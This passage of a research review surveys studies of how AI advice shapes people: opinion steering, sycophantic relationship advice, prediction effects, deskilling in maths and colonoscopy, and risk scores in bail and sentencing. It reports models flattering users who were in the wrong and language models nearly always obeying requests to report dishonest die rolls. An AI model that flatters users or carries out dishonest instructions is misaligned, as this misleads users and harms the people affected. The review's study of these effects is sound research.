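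A shift in opinion that survives disclosure does not necessarily come from being informed. Some of this shift may have, since one suggestion argued that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, which a reader might accept for good reasons. But a warning that the suggestions lean one way does not supply the arguments the assistant left out, so readers can't judge how far to correct themselves. A better test would be to show them the strongest opposing arguments and then ask for their opinion again. Until someone does that, the persistence of the shift is weak evidence that it was harmless, and a strong reason to doubt that a disclaimer would protect users.

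Removing the deliberate bias might not make such an assistant neutral either, according to *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant. The study cites political and moral biases in models that seem neutral, and adds that any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to offer.

### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Chatbots also side with users without being told to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Across 11 leading models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average,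 the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of these cases.

The researchers then tested the effect of flattering advice on 2,405 people in the United States. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. On seven-point scales, those with the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments where participants only imagined being in a conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

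This result comes the closest of these to showing a change in people's ends, because it concerns whether they still want to put things right. Some of the change could be in their beliefs, since someone who thinks he did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise. The flattering answers also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so they may have worked partly by omission, as the mostly truthful arguments for conspiracy theories did.

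Participants rated the flattering answers as better and said they were more likely to use the model again. If developers train models on users' ratings, they will therefore tend to reward flattery, and Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened. The bias can come from an ordinary measure of customer satisfaction, so a defender of neutrality cannot attribute it to a person who wanted the user to avoid apologising.

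Cheng and colleagues also tested one kind of disclosure by telling some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all of it. People trusted the supposed human more, but the advice influenced them about equally. Similarly, in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the label made no significant difference to accuracy. Cheng and colleagues' experiment is not a full test for steering, however, because nobody told participants the most important fact, that the flattering replies would have endorsed them regardless.

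The experiments also lacked a neutral reply for comparison. The advice either endorsed people's behaviour or disapproved of it, so some of the gap may have arisen because criticism made people more apologetic. A neutral reply might be hard to write, since the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. People also don't always follow AI's moral advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which they seldom did so when the advice was poorly justified.

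### Predictions without advice

A supposed prediction can change what people do even if they never hear it. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this with 1,305 people in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always contained one dollar, and Box B contained either three dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B contained three dollars only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. Participants did not know the prediction when they chose, and their choice could no longer change what was in the box.

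| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays a dollar more. Someone might still take only Box B, reasoning that the AI has probably foreseen this and filled the box. Philosophers disagree about which argument is right, and Naito and Shirado do not call giving up the dollar irrational. To test whether the AI made a difference, they told other participants that a random device had decided what went into Box B.

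In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when they thought a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, with 601 people, the shares were 45.0% and 15.3%. Exchanging messages with a chatbot before choosing made no significant difference. Across both experiments, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The dollar is a quarter of the $4 available if Box B is full and all of the money available if it is empty, so average earnings were between 10.7% and 42.9% lower than if everyone had taken both boxes, depending on the prediction.

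No AI gave advice or predicted anything, since the researchers fixed the supposed predictions in advance. Participants in the second experiment still guessed that the AI would be right about 62% of the time. That is slightly too low to justify taking only Box B, even for someone who treats her own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability q, she expects 3q dollars from Box B alone and 4 − 3q from both boxes, so taking only Box B gives her more when q is above two-thirds. People who took one box and people who took both gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy. Naito and Shirado suggest that they differed in whether they treated their own choice as linked to the prediction.

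The third experiment used everyday situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer a candidate a job, based on a prediction of whether she will attend interviews elsewhere. She must now accept or decline another interview. Across three such situations, people gave up the extra opportunity 10.6% of the time with no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had. Human predictions had the larger effect, so the experiments do not show that AI has a special influence on people.

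In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned the result after each. For half of them the AI always predicted Box B alone, and for the others it always predicted both boxes. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to its predictions, which never changed, much as in the theory of self-consistent forecasts. The improvement came from the group for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. They had reason to adapt, because Box B was empty every time. Still, 30.6% of that group took only Box B in the final round, twice the share with the random device in the second experiment, though people in that experiment had chosen only once.

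Participants in all these experiments presumably still wanted money, and they rarely explained their choices by saying they preferred one option. Their reasoning about how to get the money changed. The results are therefore good evidence that a supposed prediction can affect conduct, but not that it changes people's goals.

### Advice to cheat and delegated cheating

Researchers often measure dishonesty by asking people to roll a die in private and paying them more for reporting a higher number. Honest reports would average about 3.5. In *Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023), reports averaged 3.98 in the baseline condition and 4.59 after people read AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty. Participants who knew that an AI had written the advice were no more honest, with an average of 4.61.

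In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used the same die-roll task to study delegation rather than advice, with the machine reporting the numbers on the person's behalf. In the first experiment, 597 participants earned one cent per roll for a reported 1, up to six cents for a reported 6. About 95% were honest when they reported the results themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to tell the machine exactly what to report for each roll. About half were honest when they chose examples to train the machine, and about 15% when they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

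Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to say they want it. When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But the machines were much more likely to obey a request to cheat fully. Three language models complied 98% of the time and a fourth 79%, while many human agents refused even though they would have earned more by complying.

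These results are a warning about systems with executive autonomy. They would apply to an advisory system only if people felt the same moral distance from a dishonest report that an AI drafted but they submitted themselves. That seems possible, especially if they barely read the draft, but the experiments did not test it.

### How long the changes last

Most of these experiments measured people soon after a single session. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a few minutes' conversation with GPT-4o remained.

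Evidence about conspiracy theories is less clear. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments run in the days after the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events. One to two months later, participants' belief in other conspiracy theories was lower in some analyses but not all.

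Akbulut and colleagues studied a somewhat longer exposure, asking 992 people to talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Only some of the models had personal information about the participant. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Seeking advice from the AI could also affect how willing people said they were to seek advice from other people. But everyone in the study talked to an AI, so it is hard to separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering similar questions every day.

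Many participants in these experiments were paid volunteers from online panels, and outside a study people might not spend nine minutes debating policy with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on political persuasion by AI. It limits the influence of personal advice less, because people already seek that advice on their own. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI about relationships, and these users can return to the same chatbot for months.

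## Studies of skill and persistence after AI help is withdrawn

*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's unaided ability after regular use of an aid, and it may gradually happen to people who consult an AI system every day. It matters for neutrality as well as safety, because people are free to reject advice only if they have another way to reach an answer.

### Testing people without the aid

Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 70 of 100 patients on her own and 85 with an AI system. A year later she still gets 85 right with the system but only 60 without it. Her hospital's records would show only her steady results with the system, so someone would have to test her without it to detect the decline in her own skill.

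Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose doing this regularly and calculating how fast unaided performance changes:

change per year = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / years between tests

For this doctor the result is −10 points a year. The AI may not be the cause, since she may have grown tired of the job or started to see harder cases. Researchers therefore also need a comparison group that never had the system, and ideally they assign access at random.

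Records of everyday AI use cannot replace such tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning across society.

### Experiments with fractions and reading

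*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments with American adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

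The second experiment repeated the first with 667 people and some improvements. The third used reading comprehension questions, with 201 people. The results for the final three problems were:

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI at any point | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
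| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could qualify by copying its answers. That rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only six of the 191 with AI, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the assistant appeared. They removed similar shares of both groups, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6.

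Skipping accounts for about half of the gap in both fraction experiments. In the first, the share of problems skipped was 9 percentage points higher among people who had used AI, and the share answered wrongly was about 8 points higher. Those who skipped may have been able to solve the problem but unwilling to try, especially as they lost nothing by giving up. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do, but the experiments tested neither explanation. Participants may also have resented losing a useful tool halfway through. The comparison group in the second experiment lost a sidebar too, but it contained only worked solutions they had already seen, so they had less reason to resent losing it.

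A lack of practice, rather than a loss of skill, could explain much of the difference in wrong answers. The comparison group had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, while many people in the AI group had copied the answers.

People's later performance seemed to depend on how they had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. People who asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the comparison group's results.

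This is weak evidence that hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the assistant. The people who ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group, although both had worked without AI. The most likely reason is that more able or determined people chose to ignore it. The groups had similar scores on the test beforehand, but that test had three easy problems and may not have revealed the difference. Self-selection could also explain part of the gap between people who used the assistant for answers and those who used it for hints.

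Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects would persist for hours or days, or grow with daily use. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) similarly argues that most research on AI-assisted decisions cannot support claims about long-term skill because it measures accuracy and trust within a single session.

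### Learning a skill with AI

Some studies have followed learners for longer. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A tutoring version with more structured support reduced the harm but did not remove it. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Barcaui in which undergraduates performed worse after AI-assisted coursework, and the effect lasted.

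The closest match for a professional skill is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026), a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, then took a quiz about it. Developers who had an AI assistant for the tasks averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The sample was small, and the study measured how well developers learned something new, not whether they lost skills they already had.

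The cost of asking for help may also affect how people do once it is withdrawn. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help on request, then without it again. They asked more often when help cost them less, and those who asked did worse after it was withdrawn. As in the fractions study, the people who needed help may have been weaker to begin with. The researchers conclude that AI harms learning when it replaces people's own reasoning, so counting how often someone uses it is not enough to tell whether it harms their learning.

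AI use can also accompany better unaided work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website for programming practice and contests that does not enforce any restriction on AI. The researchers looked for a pattern in users' practice records that might reveal how they were using AI. Among users with no link to the leading international contests, those who showed more of the pattern improved more slowly. But among newer users who reached the ICPC, a university contest, those whose practice shifted further towards the pattern tended to do better without AI.

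This positive result may be partly due to how contestants are selected. People who let AI replace their practice would be unlikely to qualify, so those who remain used it well or learned in spite of it. De Jong mentions a similar result in chess, where players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to use AI feedback. Neither result shows that giving AI to an average learner would help.

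Designers can favour finishing the task by having an assistant give complete answers at once, or favour learning by having it offer hints. Either choice makes the system value-laden in a modest sense, although a textbook publisher makes a similar choice when deciding whether to print the answers at the back.

Questions or prompts meant to make users think may not work. De Jong cautions that people may learn to click through them, as they do with frequent warnings, or come to reflect only when the software tells them to. They would then depend on the prompts as well as the advice. A hospital or company that rewards speed would also have a reason to choose a product without such prompts.

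### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experienced professionals concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas she finds, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

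*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

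The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for patients on waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The doctors' total workload may have risen less, since they had stopped doing screening examinations. But the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths, so they cannot rule out that examinations became more rushed.

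The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are less common in younger people. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have increased detection. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89). They could not adjust fully for why patients came, which was unknown for more than a third of them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, Zhou (2025) considers differences between the patients a major concern and thinks some probably remain after the adjustment.

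Budzyń and colleagues defend their interpretation by pointing out that the rate fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors. It fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, though they accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on, which suggests that they were searching less actively.

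They also argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons other than AI. That is plausible, but it also makes it surprising that AI would cause them to lose a skill so quickly. A loss of vigilance seems more likely than a loss of ability, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the software was off. Patients would be worse off in either case, but a doctor might recover her attention much faster than a lost skill.

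Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had the software, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Something other than deskilling may therefore have reduced detection in all the later examinations, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI, because doctors who had become used to it were performing below their normal standard in the unaided group. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

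### Studies in Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline at a single centre in Japan that had installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. The study followed doctors for three years and tracked detection rates in 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without, matched for patients' characteristics. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved faster, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change.

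Because every doctor worked in both kinds of room, the improvement could be a benefit of AI or the ordinary result of three more years' practice. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors found more invasive cancers without the software than with it, and suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues gave the numbers as 31 without it and 16 with it. Okumura's team thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation than missed cancers, because the cancers averaged about two centimetres across. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the matching did not make the two groups fully comparable.

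In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, the Norwegian researchers Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after it was completely withdrawn. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Polyps are growths of any kind, including adenomas.

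| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After they lost it, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from the rate before they had it, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients where necessary. Six doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two did about the same.

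For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it (0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely, but a smaller one would be consistent with both studies. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because they gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have concealed some deskilling, and because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

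The Polish and Norwegian results could both be correct. In Poland, doctors alternated between days with and without AI, so they may have relaxed on the days without it. Pedersen and colleagues, whose team included one of the Polish study's researchers, suggest that this effect may fade once the software is withdrawn. The studies also used different measures. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and in Poland the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. If doctors mainly became worse at noticing tiny growths, the Norwegian study would have missed that decline.

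The colonoscopy studies give some reason to worry about doctors who switch between aided and unaided work, but they do not establish that AI causes lasting loss of skill. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, then test both groups unaided several times over the following months.

### When dependence is harmful

Di Santi and Florida recommend improving the joint performance of people and AI only if people's unaided performance does not fall. This rule seems too strict, because people can lose some skills without harm. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery did not know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. The loss came to matter less because, he says, surgeons 15 or 20 years later can deal with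 many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

Losing a skill is harmful if the aid can fail or be unavailable and someone still has to do the work. In UCSF's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique gives technical faults and lack of access as examples. How much harm results depends on how often this happens. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before she uses AI, in 36.5% with it (the average gain in the earlier trials) and in 22.4% when it is off. If the AI is off for a share f of her examinations, her overall rate is:

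36.5 × (1 − f) + 22.4 × f

The overall adenoma detection rate falls below 28.4% only if the AI is off more than about 57% of the time. A hospital where it rarely fails would still find more adenomas overall, although patients examined when it was off would be worse off. But if the detection rate with AI is the Polish figure of 25.3%, the overall rate would be lower than before even if the AI never failed. The case for accepting some deskilling therefore depends on how much the AI improves detection.

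Dependence is also harmful when people need the skill to check the aid, even if the aid never breaks down. A doctor can easily look at a spot the software has marked, but she will find a growth it missed only if she is still searching herself. The experiments with planted errors showed that even people whose skills are intact often accept bad advice, and deskilling would presumably make this worse. People may not notice the problem, either. De Jong cites a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which a language model improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their accuracy.

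It can be hard to judge in advance whether someone needs a skill, because they may need it to learn another. Liu and colleagues accept that a calculator can do fractions, but argue that students who never master them will struggle with algebra. A middle-aged accountant who forgets how to divide fractions by hand loses much less than a child who never learns, even if both get the same score on a test.

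A person may also value a skill for its own sake. Someone who enjoys writing letters to friends could reasonably regret losing the ability, even if an AI system could always write good letters for them. Here the person's own wishes should count for more than any measure of output. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston, who hopes people will consider which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to hand over. The article also cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

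Employees may not get to make that choice, since employers usually decide which tools they use and how much time they have to practise without them. If the aid is reliable and nobody needs the skill to check it, a hospital could let the skill disappear without harming patients, but a doctor who took pride in that skill would still have lost something.

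## Measured effects of advisory systems in courts and public services

Courts and public agencies have used risk scores for decades, so researchers can examine what officials did with advice when their decisions could send someone to jail or take away a service. In most of the experiments on bad advice and persuasion, participants' answers had no such consequences.

An advisory system's influence is the difference between what officials decide with its advice and what they would have decided without it, so the rate of agreement alone does not measure it. If a judge agrees with a score in 80 of 100 cases but would have agreed in 75 without seeing it, the score raised agreement by only five cases. To estimate this difference, researchers need similar cases in which the judge had no advice. They can show the advice in randomly chosen cases, or compare people whose scores fall just above and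 just below a cutoff. They can also measure how decisions changed when a system was introduced, using cases it did not cover as a comparison.

The best evidence concerns pretrial risk scores in the United States. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can await trial at home and whether he must first pay bail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man in Kentucky who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail a judge set in 2018.

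### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

From March 2011, Kentucky's court staff scored each defendant with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An officer then phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and could mention the risk level. The judge did not hear the number of points, and decided within a few minutes.

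In June 2011 a new state law advised judges not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law gave no advice about high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used about 131,000 cases to compare defendants covered by the advice with high-risk defendants, before and after the law. The share of covered defendants for whom judges set no money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%. That is a large change, but judges still set money bail in more than half of the cases where the advice was against it.

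The effect on who stayed in jail was smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4. The two results are compatible because many defendants can pay bail and would have been released even if the judge had required it.

Albright mainly asked whether the recommendation had an effect of its own. Before the law, judges could already hear the risk level, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. If advice works only by informing people, adding the recommendation should have had no effect.

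The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, and this complicates the estimate. Albright estimated how often judges already used the levels from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing it changed the rate of release without money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). At the boundary between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation stops, the gap in lenient decisions grew by 6.2 points after the law. Allowing for the judges who were newly using the levels, Albright attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 points of this growth to the recommendation itself. Just above the boundary, 16% of defendants received lenient decisions, so this is a relative increase of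 30% to 40%.

The explanation Albright favours is blame. In a simple model, a judge demands money when

chance of misconduct × blame for leniency > chance of detention × cost of detaining

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or being rearrested, and the judge would suffer 10 units of blame if he did. Leniency then has an expected loss of 2 units. Suppose also that demanding money has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which the judge regards as a loss of 3 units. Its expected loss is 1.5, so she demands money. If the legislature has recommended leniency and will share the blame, her part might fall to 7 units. The expected loss from leniency is then 1.4, so she lets him go, although her opinion of him has not changed.

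The results fit this model but do not prove it, because nobody measured blame. Judges may also have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier not to give a reason. Under any of these explanations, the advice changed decisions for reasons other than giving judges better information.

Albright reports in slides that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The statewide racial gap can also widen if judges in mostly white counties follow lenient advice more often than judges elsewhere, even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

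### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Virginia's legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and from July 2002 courts across the state used a score at sentencing to identify them. The score estimated who would be convicted of another felony within three years, using factors such as age, criminal record, employment and marital status. It applied to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

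The judge received a cover sheet with the guidelines' recommended sentencing range. An official ticked a box beneath it, labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", if the defendant scored below the cutoff. Judges could find the exact score on later pages, but the papers did not include how likely a person with that score was to reoffend.

Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) reports that judges followed the algorithm's recommendation of an alternative to prison in only 44% of cases. The rules made the recommendation easy to ignore. Judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the recommendation only added a permitted option, so they could still impose the usual prison term without explanation.

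The tick recommending leniency still had some influence. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The designers had intended the score only to reduce punishment, yet the overall incarceration rate for eligible offenders did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges also responded to a missing tick, becoming harsher with people the score did not recommend for leniency.

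A separate score for sex offenders had the opposite purpose. A high score raised the maximum recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%, and nothing in the system recommended shorter sentences. Yet after the score was introduced, sentences for rape fell by about 24% on average. Several judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have protected judges from criticism when they gave shorter sentences, as the recommendation may have in Kentucky.

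Judges departed from the nonviolent score mainly because of defendants' age. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous terms of incarceration added only nine. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they continued to do so. Among defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison. Use of the score still raised young defendants' likelihood of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but full compliance would have raised it by an estimated 15.

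The score measured the risk of another conviction, but the judges also cared about how much a 19-year-old deserved to be punished, so these departures were not simply mistakes. Their leniency may still have reduced the score's benefit. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that using the score reduced reoffending. In the later published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024), strict adherence to the score would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people.

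The evidence on race is mixed. Statewide, the score had no detectable effect on the gap between Black and white defendants, though the estimates could not rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the courts that responded most to the score, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Among defendants with scores above the cutoff, judges were also about 3 percentage points less likely to be lenient with Black defendants than with white ones. Below the cutoff, there was no significant difference in the 2019 paper, but according to the abstract of another version (AI Incident Database, 2019), judges followed lenient advice more often for white defendants.

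Judges also differed in whether they used the score. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, about half said they always or almost always considered it, while 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. One judge told interviewers that using the score was like going to a psychic.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The studies in Kentucky and Virginia compare different groups of defendants, so other changes in the law or in the mix of cases could distort their results. Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by showing court officials a score called the Public Safety Assessment in about half of first hearings, chosen at random, between June 2017 and December 2019. The officials did not have to follow the score, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

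The score uses the defendant's age and roughly eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for violence. A fixed formula combines these with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which releases the defendant on a promise to return.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. They calculated the recommendation even where the judge never saw it, so one can tell how often the two would have agreed anyway. Their counts give these rates:

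| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed when the advice was a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Judge agreed when the advice was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Judge departed from the advice, all cases | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the advice reduced the judge's disagreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. The judge followed the advice three-quarters of the time after seeing it, but that figure alone overstates the judge's reliance on it, because most of the agreement would have happened without it. Even with the advice, the judge rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. Overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because the advice made some decisions harsher and others more lenient.

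It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have behaved well on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the randomisation to get around this. Suppose that without the advice, 60 of every 100 defendants receive a signature bond and behave well, while 15 receive one and miss court. With the advice, the figures are 63 and 14. Random assignment means that each group contains about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so if three more of them get signature bonds, three fewer must be getting needless cash bail. The judge also releases one fewer person who misses court, so the advice prevents four errors per 100, even though nobody knows the total number of errors in either group.

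In the real data, the judge's error rate did not change significantly when the advice was available, for white or non-white defendants. Following the recommendations automatically would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, also found little overall effect and no substantial change in racial differences, but found some signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky.

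These calculations count a needless demand for bail and a missed court date as equally bad. The formula for thresholds implies that weighing them differently could change how the options rank. The same officials heard cases with and without the score, so they might have learned from it which facts to look for and applied that knowledge in cases without it. If so, the trial would understate the score's influence.

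Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) found in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* that when Travis County, Texas, introduced a risk score, judges released more people without money bail and fewer people stayed in jail. Policy as well as prediction may explain why the score had more effect there than in Wisconsin, since a county can introduce a score as part of an effort to detain fewer people.

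### Police, child welfare and health care

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases.

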